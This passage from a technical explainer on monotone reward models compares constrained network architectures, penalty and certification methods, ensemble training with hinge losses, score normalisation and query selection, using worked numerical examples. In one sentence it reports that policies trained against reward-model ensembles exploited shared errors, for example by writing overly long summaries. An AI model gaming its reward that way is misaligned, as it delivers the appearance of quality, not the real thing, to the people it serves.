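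The added term also gives untested attributes a useful starting value. Suppose λ = 1 and g is linear, initialised at zero and trained on A, B and C. Then g = c(x₁ − x₂), so r = (1 + c)x₁ + (1 − c)x₂. Before training, c = 0 and D already ranks first. At c = 0.5 the scores are 0.7 for A, 1.0 for B, 1.3 for C and 1.6 for D. The second attribute drops out and D ties with C only if c reaches its limit of 1. A penalty on large weights pulls c towards zero and the score towards an equally weighted sum, so the penalty now favours the right answer.

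The upper limit of 2λ can be too low. Kim and Lee (2024) object in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* that the network cannot fit data with steeper slopes. In the example, the gap between C and B can't exceed 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the model can't predict more than a 65% chance that the person prefers C. The builder can choose a larger λ or, with the same effect, multiply the score gap by a learned β.

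Limiting the slope also limits the effect of measurement errors in the attributes. If a judge's accuracy score is wrong by 0.1, the reward changes by at most 0.2λ. Particle physicists wanted both this robustness and monotonicity for the LHCb experiment at CERN, which uses the design to decide in real time which collisions to keep. Candidate particles that travel further before decaying should count as more interesting, but an unconstrained network rejected some that had travelled very far. The monotone network did not reject them.

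The activation also matters, because the score is flat in an attribute only where g falls at the maximum rate, and ReLU makes this hard by blocking part of the signal. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* cites a proof that a ReLU network with such weight limits can't represent |x| when λ = 1. It uses GroupSort instead, which sorts the values in small groups of units, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). Sorting passes every value on with a slope of 1. There is a proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any function within the slope limit, but it applies to a different way of rescaling the weights. No proof exists for the scheme described above, though the developers found no function that a deep enough network failed to fit.

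The limit must also apply to each slope separately. If it applied to the length of the whole gradient, g could not fall at rate λ in two attributes at once, so r could never be flat in both. According to *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, batch normalisation can push the slope over the limit when it divides by a small variance, and makes the network much flatter than it needs to be when it divides by a large one.

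### Exponentiated and confluence units

Kim and Lee return to positive weights but change how free inputs enter the network. Each hidden layer has three groups of units:

- Exponentiated units receive the constrained attributes through weights of the form e^w. They use ReLU-n, which leaves values between 0 and n unchanged and clips everything else to that range.
- ReLU units process the free inputs with weights of any sign.
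- Confluence units also process the free inputs with weights of any sign, but they use ReLU-n and pass their results to the exponentiated units of the next layer.

Constrained attributes pass only through positive weights and non-decreasing activations, so the score is monotone in them. ReLU-n bends upwards at 0 and downwards at n, and the downward bend allows diminishing returns.

The confluence units let free inputs change the effect of constrained ones. Without them, the two kinds of input would be combined only in the final sum, so accuracy, for example, would have the same effect on the reward whatever the question's topic. Kim and Lee tested this on the function x₁ + αx₁³x₂² + x₂, with only x₁ constrained. At α = 1, the mean squared error was 0.58 with confluence units and 8.35 without them. At α = 20, it was 23 with them and 2,341 without them. Runje and Shankaranarayana's second design,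 which feeds the output of a free network into a monotone one, has the same purpose, but Kim and Lee's design connects the free and constrained parts at every layer.

The method's main appeal is that constraining more attributes adds little to the training time. In a test with 220 inputs, training took about 79 seconds whether 10 or 200 of them were constrained. This is a clear advantage over lattices and solver-based methods, but ordinary non-negative weights have it too.

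ReLU-n is flat for inputs below 0 or above n, so units can stop learning. Kim and Lee start w between −20 and 2, which makes most of the weights tiny, and replace the zero gradient of inactive units with a small number such as 0.01. They criticise other methods because they manipulate weights during training, but replacing the gradient also departs from ordinary gradient descent. As with other bounded activations, the score levels off when the attributes are very high.

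### Penalising negative slopes

A soft constraint adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the score slopes the wrong way. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* does this point by point and needs no change to the network. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* uses the penalty

R = average over sampled points of Σ max(0, −∂r/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum covers the constrained inputs, and minimises loss + μR. It draws 1,024 new points at each training step, spread uniformly over the inputs' whole range, so the penalty also applies where there are no data. The extra cost comes from differentiating the slopes themselves with respect to the weights.

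A squared penalty usually leaves a small violation. In the linear example, the comparisons always push w₂ down, while the penalty's opposing force vanishes as w₂ approaches zero. With μ = 1 and w₁ = 2, the two balance at w₂ ≈ −0.05, so D scores 0.03 below C. A larger μ shrinks the gap but never closes it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* reports the same pattern in practice, with minimum slopes slightly below zero, and adds a small constant to the penalty. One way to do this is to penalise every slope below 0.1 instead of below 0. In the example, w₂ then settles near +0.05 and D ranks first.

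The sampled points can still miss a narrow region where the score falls. With a handful of attributes, thousands of training steps cover the range well. But if the free inputs include a text embedding with thousands of dimensions, most sampled points will look nothing like real answers, and the penalty may have little effect on how the model scores real ones.

### Comparing the score with a reference trend

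*DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) argues that such penalties lack a standard for the correct trend. Its method, Domain-Informed Monotonicity, fits a straight line to the model's current predictions for each constrained attribute. It then sorts the predictions in a batch from lowest to highest and compares each increase with the increase along the line. Wherever the prediction rises by less than the line, the method adds the squared shortfall to the penalty.

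This penalty can be zero for a model with the wrong sign, because the line is fitted to the model's own predictions and slopes the same way they do. With weights (1, −1), the scores of A, B and C are −0.6, 0 and 0.6, while their second attributes are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The fitted line has a slope of −2 and matches the scores exactly, so the penalty is zero even though D would score below C.

The method can also penalise a correct curve. If the score is √x and the batch contains x = 0, 0.25 and 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.92. Between the last two points the line rises by 0.69 and the score by only 0.5, so the method counts a violation even though √x never falls. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line can bias the model where the true relationship is curved. They report lower squared errors in most of their tests, so the penalty may be a useful regulariser. However,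 it does not guarantee monotonicity, and it discourages diminishing returns.

### Training on counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents COMET, a method that searches for violations of monotonicity. It translates a ReLU network into arithmetic conditions and uses a solver to search for two inputs that differ in one constrained attribute and have scores in the wrong order. The solver will find such a pair if one exists. Searching one attribute at a time is enough, because an increase in several attributes can be split into increases in one attribute at a time. Training then continues with corrected versions of the pairs found. For a reward model, a natural correction would be an artificial comparison in which the dominant outcome is preferred.

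Retraining may remove some violations and create others, so COMET guarantees monotonicity by correcting scores at prediction time. One version replaces each score with the highest score of any outcome that is no better on the constrained attributes and equal on the rest. A better outcome has more outcomes below it, so its corrected score can't be lower. With weights (1, −1) and attributes between 0 and 1, the corrected scores are A 0.2, B 0.5, C 0.8 and D 0.8. The correction removes the reversal but leaves C and D tied, because it adds no information about how much the second attribute is worth.

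The correction requires a solver run for every score. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* notes that the solver's running time rises steeply with the size of the network and the number of constrained attributes. The correction would be impractical for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, which may need millions of scores.

### Certifying a trained network

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* instead runs the solver at the end of training. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has the form r(x) = Σ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Its slope in input i is the sum of aⱼwⱼᵢ over the units that are on at x. The method gives each unit a variable zⱼ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and searches for the lowest slope over the permitted range of x. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the lowest slope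 is zero or more, the network is monotone in input i over that range.

For example, the network r(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, has slope 2 when only the first unit is on and slope 1 when both are, so it passes certification. The slope would be −1 if only the second unit were on, but no x in the range makes this happen, and the solver can use the linear conditions to rule it out. The network has a negative weight, so it would fail a check of weight signs, yet it is monotone and has diminishing returns, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot represent. Paths with a negative product of weights are common in trained networks. In one certified network, they made up 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output.

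The penalty weight μ starts at 1, and each time the trained network fails the monotonicity check, μ rises tenfold and training starts again. For deeper networks, the method splits the layers into pairs and certifies each pair separately, so it can reject a network that is monotone as a whole but not in every pair. The penalty therefore applies to every pair during training.

The check took under 4 seconds with 100 hidden units on a 48-core computer, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables. A solver can stop early and still certify the network once it has shown that the lowest slope can't be negative. Wang and colleagues retrain an ensemble after every new comparison, so even a few seconds per check would add up, because each network needs its own certificate and may need several rounds of training.

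Kim and Lee list this method as not guaranteeing monotonicity, because training with a penalty may never produce a network that passes. A network that does pass is proven monotonic, but only over the range that the solver searched, so the score may still fall when an optimiser finds outcomes beyond that range.

### Choosing a method

A reward model with five attributes and 20 comparisons is small enough for almost any of these methods, so the builder rarely has to give up the guarantee to save time. A hard constraint makes most sense when the attribute's direction is certain and an optimiser will search for high scores. The Lipschitz design is especially suitable when there are few comparisons, because untested attributes start with a positive effect. A lattice is easier to inspect, since each entry is the score of a particular outcome.

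Soft constraints make more sense when the assumed direction of an effect is only probably right, because enough contrary comparisons in the training data can override a penalty. They also suit developers who cannot change the network's structure. The table includes non-negative weights with sigmoid activations for comparison.

| Method | Number of monotone inputs | Guarantee | Smoothness | Training cost | Diminishing returns |
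|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Any | Everywhere | Smooth | Low, but gradients can be small | Yes |
| Calibrated lattice | Up to about 16 per lattice | Everywhere, if inputs are clipped to the grid | Kinks at grid lines and calibrator points | Low for few inputs; table doubles with each one | Yes, with calibrators or more grid points |
| Integral of a positive network | One per integral | Everywhere, apart from integration error | Smooth | Many network passes per score | Yes |
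| Lipschitz network plus rising term | Any | Everywhere | Kinks, but limited slope | Low; λ needs choosing | Yes, with slopes up to 2λ |
| Exponentiated and confluence units | Tested up to 200 | Everywhere | Kinks and flat regions | Low; needs careful starting weights | Yes |
| Gradient penalty | Any | None | Same as the chosen network | Moderate | Yes |
| Domain-Informed Monotonicity | Any | None | Same as the chosen network | Low | Penalises them |
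| Counterexamples (COMET) | Few | Only with correction at prediction time | Kinks | High, and slow predictions | Yes |
| Penalty plus certification | Several, in a small network | Within the searched range, after passing | Kinks with ReLU | High; repeated training and checks | Yes |

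## Training on few comparisons and measuring uncertainty

Ten or twenty comparisons leave many monotone scores possible, so after choosing an architecture the builder needs a training method that also shows where the score is still uncertain. The Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble (MoNNE), which Wang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trains eight networks and measures how much they disagree. Each round has five steps:

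1. Start eight networks with positive weights from different random values.
2. Train each network on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. Convert the eight sets of scores to a common scale.
4. Use the scores and their disagreement to choose the next design to test and the next pair of outcomes to show the person.
5. Add the person's answer to the data and train again.

### The hinge loss

For each comparison, Wang and colleagues use the loss

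loss = max(0, 1 − α · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

where α is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. The loss is zero once the chosen outcome leads by at least 1/α. With α = 1, it compares with the Bradley–Terry loss as follows:

| Lead of the chosen outcome | Hinge loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
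| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 |

The hinge loss and the Bradley–Terry loss treat mistakes similarly, but the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so training with it keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign. Wang and colleagues stop training as soon as the hinge loss is zero.

Stopping early helps with the four outcomes from the earlier sections, where the person preferred C = (0.8, 0.2) to B = (0.5, 0.5) and B to A = (0.2, 0.8). If the linear score has exponential weights that both start at 1, and α stays at 1, the hinge loss reaches zero when 0.3(w₁ − w₂) = 1. Under the Adam optimiser, this happens at weights of roughly 3.6 and 0.28, so D = (0.8, 0.8) still scores about 0.17 higher than C. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the second weight would keep falling towards zero. The hinge loss can't replace the constraint, because an unconstrained linear score that starts at zero stops at (1.67,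 −1.67) and ranks C above D.

The hinge loss also discards information about how strongly people prefer one outcome. If 90% of people choose the first of two outcomes, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. If 60% choose it, the best gap is 0.4. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1 in both cases. This matters little when one person answers each question once, but it is a drawback when many annotators judge the same pairs or when the size of the reward affects training. Wang and colleagues did not test the same ensemble with a Bradley–Terry loss.

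Sometimes a person considers two outcomes equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the inability to represent such ties as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. When two outcomes have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred, but it has no separate probability for "no preference". Wang and colleagues propose adding |r(first) − r(second)| to the loss for each tied pair.

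Rescaling can shrink this term without bringing the tied outcomes closer together relative to the others, because α doesn't multiply it. If the tied outcomes' scores differ by 0.5, the term adds 0.5 to the loss. Dividing every score by ten and multiplying α by ten cuts that to 0.05 and leaves the hinge terms unchanged. Multiplying the tie term by α as well would prevent this.

### Scale invariance

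The same rescaling causes a more general problem. r and 10r rank all outcomes in the same order, so they fit the same choices. This property is called scale invariance. The plain Bradley–Terry model avoids it by fixing a unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives that model from a more general one, partly by setting the scale of a logistic distribution to 1. Learning α or β removes the fixed unit. Even when α is fixed, the hinge loss is zero for any large enough multiple of a correct score.

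Scale invariance is harmless for a single network that only has to rank outcomes, but it makes averaging the raw scores of several networks meaningless. As an example, we can use three linear scores with positive weights, all of which fit the person's two choices with zero hinge loss, and a new outcome E = (0.5, 0.9). E dominates A and B, but it is better than C on one feature and worse on the other, so neither the comparisons nor the monotonicity constraint determines whether C or E ranks higher.

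| Weights | C, raw | E, raw | C, normalised | E, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (9, 5) | 8.2 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| (100, 10) | 82.0 | 59.0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Average | 33.1 | 26.1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Two of the three scores rank E first, but the raw average is highest for C because the third score uses much larger numbers. C's raw scores range from 8.2 to 82, which looks like great uncertainty even though all three rank C highest among the outcomes the person has judged.

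Wang and colleagues therefore normalise the output of each network j:

normalised score = (rⱼ(x) − maxⱼ) / σⱼ, where σⱼ = √(Σ (rⱼ(y) − μⱼ)² / m).

The sum covers the outcomes that the person has compared. Network j gives these outcomes a highest score of maxⱼ and an average score of μⱼ, and m is the number of comparisons. Under the first score in the table, A gets 6.8, B gets 8.0 and C gets 9.2, so the maximum is 9.2, the average is 8.0 and σ = √(2.88 / 2) = 1.2. E's normalised score is then (10.4 − 9.2) / 1.2 = 1.

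After normalisation, a positive score means that a network ranks an outcome above everything the person has compared so far. Zero is therefore a useful baseline for a search that tries to improve on the best known outcome. Wang and colleagues value a candidate design by averaging, across all eight networks, its improvement over the best measured design. Without normalisation, the network with the largest scores would dominate that average too.

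*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds rewards for coding agents from comparisons between their attempts at a task. It subtracts the average score instead of the highest. It also divides by the standard deviation, because the scores describe relative preferences within one task and have no common scale across tasks.

### Ensembles of language-model reward models

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores causes a similar problem for ensembles of language-model reward models, because the constant can differ between networks. Averaging across networks preserves the ranking of answers to a prompt, because every answer gains the same amount, but taking the minimum can change the ranking. If one of two networks adds 100 to all its scores, the other supplies the minimum for every answer, and the first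 network's scores have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the two scores towards opposite values such as 0.75 and −0.75. This removes the arbitrary constant without restricting the difference between the scores.

Their experiments also show that disagreement between reward models is worth measuring, because an accuracy test on familiar data would miss most of it. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. On the two tasks with preference data, the accuracies of the 25 reward models at each size had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

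The networks must also differ enough for their disagreement to be informative. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gave each network in its ensemble a different random final layer and counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, that ensemble gave poor results, possibly because all its networks started from the same pretrained model. In their tests, varying the pretraining seed worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed. MoNNE's networks don't start from a pretrained model, and each trains on every comparison. Dropping half the data would leave each network with about five comparisons at the start of a small problem.

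Even varied ensembles fail when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained against ensembles still exploited shared errors, for example by writing overly long summaries. In a monotone ensemble, the constraint itself is an obvious source of shared error. If the builder has chosen the wrong direction for an attribute, all eight networks share that error, and their agreement may be mistaken for certainty.

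### The training settings

Wang and colleagues use the following settings for each of the eight networks:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 100 and 10 units |
| Weights | Exponential of an unconstrained number |
| Starting values | Exponents from −6 − 1/s to 1/s, and biases from −1/s to 1/s, for a unit with s inputs |
| Optimiser | Adam, with a step size falling from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
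| Length of training | Up to 1,600 epochs (passes through the comparisons), or until the hinge loss is zero |

The activation is Swish, so the gap in the guarantee described earlier remains. Wang and colleagues also tried tanh, which is strictly increasing, and ReLU, but often ran into numerical instability with both.

The small starting weights need many training steps to grow. Adam moves each exponent by roughly the step size per update, so with one update per epoch, an exponent can rise by about 8 over 1,600 epochs. That multiplies the weight by about 3,000, enough to take it from 0.0025 to around 8.

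Wang and colleagues chose a shallow network because the training set is small. They also tried a smaller network with one hidden layer of 100 units and a larger one with three hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units. With two attributes, the chosen network has 1,321 weights and biases, compared with 401 for the smaller network and 11,421 for the larger. The learned curves looked similar, and no depth was best on all six test problems. The chosen network's performance was intermediate throughout, and the larger network took much longer to train. The chosen size is therefore a compromise between performance and training time, and the tests don't show that it is the best choice.

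Even the middle design has over a hundred times more parameters than a typical starting set has comparisons, so keeping the network small isn't enough to determine the score. As the refitted linear example showed, the weight of an untested attribute depends largely on its starting value. The ensemble's spread therefore depends partly on the range of starting weights, which the builder chooses. A narrower range would make the eight networks agree more without any new evidence from the person.

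Training the whole ensemble took between 3.5 and 5.6 seconds on a laptop processor, depending on the problem. That is fast enough to retrain it after every answer, especially when each new design needs an expensive test.

### Why Bayesian neural networks did badly

A Bayesian neural network can also measure uncertainty, without training several networks from different starting points. The builder specifies a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and updates it with the comparisons. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) then draws many sets of weights from the updated distribution, and the spread of the resulting scores measures the uncertainty.

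HMC matched the ensemble when Wang and colleagues gave both methods direct measurements of four synthetic functions, but it did much worse with comparisons. In the simplest test, the true utility was x₁ + 2x₂, so a linear model only had to learn that w₂ is twice w₁. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit found this ratio from 20 comparisons. HMC also got the ratio right on average, but the correlation between the two weights across its samples was only 0.75, whereas a fixed ratio would give 1. Many samples therefore made the wrong trade-off. The correlation was 0.85 with 40 comparisons and reached about 0.95 only with 100.

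A network learning a curve with one input needed far more data. With 100 comparisons, it fit the curve poorly, and the distribution of its last-layer weights had barely moved from the prior. It fit much better with 2,000.

Wang and colleagues blame a conflict between scale invariance and the prior. Comparisons determine the weights only relative to one another, so a large w₁ should come with a large w₂, but the prior makes the weights independent. This explanation is plausible, but the linear test does not isolate the cause. Independent normal priors with equal variances favour no particular ratio of weights, but they discourage large weights, which keeps the score gaps small. If a choice across a small gap counts as weak evidence, the model will learn slowly even from a person who makes no mistakes. A wider prior or a learned scale might then help.

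Variational inference, which fits an approximate distribution over the weights, gave more usable results. Wang and colleagues multiplied the term that keeps the weights close to the prior by only 0.00001, so the prior had little influence. Training took one to two minutes, compared with a few seconds for the ensemble.

### Choosing the next question

When each answer takes a person's time, the builder should ask the most useful question. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) defines a question's value as the expected gain in utility from being able to change the recommended outcome after hearing the answer. Without that answer, the builder would recommend the outcome with the highest expected utility given the answers so far.

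Computing this value directly is slow, because the builder would have to update the model for each possible answer to each candidate pair. The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is a shortcut:

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = expected value of max(r(y₁), r(y₂)).

EUBO is the expected utility of recommending whichever option the person chooses, assuming they answer without error. For an ensemble, the builder takes the higher of the two normalised scores from each network and averages the results. For C and E in the table above, the higher scores are 1.00, 0.67 and 0, which gives an EUBO of 0.56. Recommending E without asking has an expected utility of 0.27, so asking first adds almost 0.3. Every other pair among A, B, C and E has an EUBO of 0.27 or less, so the builder asks the person to choose between C and E.

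EUBO scores a pair by the expected utility of its better outcome, so it favors questions about outcomes that might be worth choosing. A pair of poor outcomes can have a low EUBO even when the networks are evenly split on which is better. This suits a search for the best design, but a reward model that must also score poor outcomes accurately would need some questions chosen differently.

*qEUBO* (2023) extends the rule to questions with more than two options and proves that the expected shortfall from the best possible choice goes to zero as the number of questions grows. With a closely related rule based on expected improvement, the shortfall does not always go to zero. *qEUBO* also found a substantial benefit from offering more than two options per question. It leaves other kinds of probabilistic model to future work, so its results may not carry over to a network ensemble.

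Lin and colleagues let the builder ask about hypothetical outcomes, so a person can answer several questions in one sitting without waiting for new experiments. Wang and colleagues allow only measured outcomes. Sixteen outcomes form just 120 pairs, so a program can calculate the value of each pair.

### The independent variant

Wang and colleagues replace EUBO with a version they call independent EUBO (IEUBO). It summarises each outcome by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its normalised scores, and treats the two scores as independent normal variables. The expected maximum then has a closed formula:

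IEUBO = μ₁Φ(t) + μ₂Φ(−t) + sφ(t), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and φ(t) is its density at t. In the example, E has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.81, while C has zero for both. This gives s = 0.81 and t = 0.34, so

IEUBO = 0.27 × 0.63 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.38 = 0.48.

Wang and colleagues found that IEUBO led to better designs than EUBO in most of their tests with noisy answers. They suggest this is because mistaken answers cause the networks to learn false correlations between outcomes, which IEUBO ignores. Without noise, EUBO was equally good or occasionally better.

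IEUBO also ignores correlations that the constraint guarantees. Suppose one outcome narrowly dominates another, and their scores have means of 1.0 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 1. As explained earlier, the dominated outcome adds nothing under EUBO, so the pair's value is exactly 1.0. IEUBO treats the two scores as unrelated and gives 1.52. It can therefore select a question whose answer the builder already knows.

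### Leaving out dominated pairs

The builder can avoid this by removing every dominated pair before applying either formula. Wang and colleagues' algorithm searches all pairs of measured outcomes, so this filter would have to be added. If all attributes are constrained and vary independently, the filter would remove about 60 of the 120 pairs among 16 outcomes when there are two attributes, but fewer than one on average when there are nine.

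Asking about dominated pairs can also do harm when answers are noisy. If the person picks the dominated outcome by mistake, no monotone network can give it a higher score, so the hinge loss for that comparison never falls below 1. Training then runs for all 1,600 epochs and keeps pushing down the weights of the attributes on which the rejected outcome was better. If the builder asks a few such questions to check the constraints, it is safer to keep the answers out of the training data.

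## Testing the finished model and what the constraint does not prevent

The linear score that ranked C above D showed that a low training loss is not enough. Before using the model, the builder should also check how it ranks dominated pairs, how it responds to a new comparison, and what happens when an optimiser searches for high scores.

### Counting wrongly ranked pairs

When there are many attributes, one random outcome rarely dominates another, so it is better to construct the pairs. The builder draws a random outcome, raises one constrained attribute, keeps every other input the same and scores both versions. The model fails on that pair if the improved version scores lower.

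Raising several attributes at once can hide a mistake. Suppose a linear score has weights (1, −0.1). If both attributes rise by independent random amounts between 0 and 1, only 5% of the pairs reveal the wrong sign, whereas every pair reveals it if only the second attribute rises.

Long steps can hide mistakes too. For example, with attributes between 0 and 1, a single Swish unit with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −2 scores −0.24 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), so a step from the first corner to the second passes. But the score falls as either attribute increases wherever the two add up to less than about 0.72, so very short steps fail from 26% of random starting points. A test should therefore mix short and long steps.

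The range of attribute values tested also matters. With a bias of −1, the same unit passes every test when the attributes lie between 0 and 1, but if they can go down to −1, short steps fail from 37% of starting points. A search can easily reach such low values when an attribute is minus the cost and some options are more expensive than any in the data. The test pairs should therefore cover everything the optimiser can reach, not just the range of the training comparisons.

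It also helps to write the pairs in their original units, such as prices of 3 cents and 5 cents, and run them through the same code that prepares the network's inputs. The test then catches a missing minus sign, which a test on the prepared inputs would miss.

For a network with a hard constraint, any failure larger than rounding error points to a bug. For example, accuracy may be entering through the unconstrained part of the network as well as the constrained part, or a layer may use an activation function that sometimes decreases. For a soft constraint, the builder needs to know how often the score falls and by how much. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so the size of a fall is meaningful only relative to the spread of scores among outcomes the person has compared.

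If 10,000 random pairs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That bound isn't enough if an optimiser will search for high scores. Only a structural guarantee or a solver's certificate rules out any remaining failures.

### Finding flat regions

A network that gives every outcome the same score passes all of these tests, so the builder should count ties separately. The builder can reasonably count a pair as tied if its score gap is less than 1% of the spread in scores among the compared outcomes. The linear score that clipping produced earlier, with weights (2, 0), never ranks a dominated outcome above the one that dominates it, but it produces a tie whenever only the second attribute improves.

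Ties become more common beyond the training range if the activations level off. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17. When that happens throughout a layer, the top candidates get the same score, and best-of-N sampling picks among them arbitrarily.

Some flat regions are correct, because people can stop caring about an attribute above a certain level. To check whether a region is one of these, the builder can ask a few people to choose between outcomes at opposite ends of it. If they consistently pick the better one, the score levels off too early. Adding a small positive multiple of each constrained attribute to the score removes the ties and keeps the model monotone, but the builder has to guess the size of the multiple.

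### Responding to a new comparison

Monotonicity in an input concerns how one trained model scores two different outcomes. We would also expect an outcome's score to rise when the model is retrained after a person says they prefer that outcome to something else. This is a separate property, and a model can have either one without the other.

The original Bradley–Terry model learns a separate score for each outcome and uses no attributes. With a penalty on large scores, a win always raises the winner's score. But after the person has ranked C above B and B above A, C has a positive score, while D, which nobody has compared, stays at zero. The model therefore ranks C above D even though D dominates C and the model has responded correctly to every comparison.

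The reverse can happen with a linear score that has positive weights. Suppose the weights are (2, 1), and a person says they prefer P to Q. One gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a step size of 1, changes the weights to (1.55, 1.08). Both stay positive, so the model is monotone before and after:

| Outcome | Attributes | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (preferred) | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
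| Q (rejected) | (0.9, 0.3) | 2.10 | 1.72 |
| R (not compared) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.54 |

P's score has risen relative to Q's, as it should, but has fallen in absolute terms. Only differences between scores matter, so the fall would have no effect if every score had dropped by the same amount. But P's lead over R has also shrunk, from 0.50 to 0.36, even though the only new information favoured P.

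Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler case in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, where a person prefers (1, 0) to (2, 0). Training lowers the first weight, which also lowers the preferred outcome's score. They consider this a defect and worry that people who see an outcome's score fall after they chose it may want to withdraw their answer, or may start answering tactically to steer the model.

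For a reward model with named attributes, though, the drop can be a sensible inference. The person who chose P gave up a lot of the first attribute for a little of the second, which suggests that the first is worth less than the model had assumed. P has more of that first attribute than R does. Models that generalise through numerical attributes can make this adjustment.

### What happens in language models

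Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, looked for the same effect in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback and recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected answers before and after each gradient step. The chosen answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's sometimes rose. The base models behaved as expected more often than the instruction-tuned ones, but Bareilles and colleagues describe this difference as far from robust.

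Their theory separates several properties that "monotone" might refer to here. Suppose a person prefers answer y to answer z:

| Property | What must not happen | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | y's lead over z shrinks | For small changes, under mild conditions |
| Individual score | y's score falls or z's rises | Under a condition that language models are very unlikely to meet |
| Fully pairwise | y's lead over any other answer shrinks | For models with a separate score per answer |
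| Individual probability | The policy generates y less often or z more often | Whenever the fully pairwise property holds |

Each property has further versions. The change in the data can be a new comparison or a stronger version of an old one, and it can be very small (local) or of any size (global). The effect can be measured after a single gradient step or at the minimum of the loss.

The gap between y and z can grow while both scores fall. If y's score drops from 2.0 to 1.5 and z's from 1.0 to 0.2, the gap grows from 1.0 to 1.3. The Llama results therefore do not contradict the pairwise property.

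For a very small gradient step on one comparison, the effect on y's score is proportional to

‖g_y‖² − g_y · g_z,

where g_y and g_z are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the weights. The score falls if the gradients overlap too much. In a linear model, the gradients are just the attributes. For P and Q, this gives 0.25 − 0.39 = −0.14, so P's score falls. The effect on the gap is proportional to ‖g_y − g_z‖², which is never negative.

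### The guarantee for the gap

The main theorem of Bareilles and colleagues covers training to a minimum of the loss. It adds the comparison "y beats z" with a tiny weight ε and works out how far the minimum moves:

1. At the old minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero.
2. The new comparison adds a gradient of −εα·g, where g = g_y − g_z and α is positive. For the Bradley–Terry loss, α is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice.
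3. To bring the total gradient back to zero, the weights move by about εα·H⁻¹g, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.
4. The gap therefore changes by about εα·gᵀH⁻¹g, which is positive if H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

These conditions exclude many small reward models. The scores and the loss must both be smooth in the weights, which rules out ReLU at its kinks and the hinge loss. The loss must also always favour a larger gap, which rules out the squared loss (1 − gap)² used by IPO, a variant of DPO. Under that loss, if y already leads by 3, a new comparison in y's favour pulls the lead back towards 1. Finally, H must be positive definite. When a network with 1,321 parameters is trained on 20 comparisons, the loss usually stays flat in many directions, so H isn't positive definite unless the loss includes a penalty on the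 weights.

A simpler argument covers hard constraints and the hinge loss if training always reaches the lowest possible loss. Let F be the loss on the old comparisons and ℓ the loss on the new one. The old model minimises F, so the new model's F can't be lower. The new model minimises F + ℓ, so its ℓ must then be at least as low as the old model's. For the Bradley–Terry loss, a lower ℓ means a larger lead for the preferred outcome. The same holds for a hinge loss with a fixed margin, unless the lead already exceeded the margin.

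The argument applies to any set of permitted weights, so the pairwise property still holds when the weights must be positive. If a retrained monotone network gives the preferred outcome a smaller lead, training has probably stopped at a different or worse solution. Bareilles and colleagues also prove a global version of their theorem for convex problems, typically those with linear scores and a penalty on large weights.

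### Models whose winners always rise

Fageot and colleagues ask whether a model can generalise to new outcomes and still guarantee that a winner's score rises. Their answer is a linear generalised Bradley–Terry model with a diffusion prior. "Generalised" means that a person can state how strongly they prefer one outcome, for example with a number c between −1 and 1. Each outcome a has a list of features xₐ, called its embedding, and its score is θₐ = β·xₐ. Training finds the weights β that minimise

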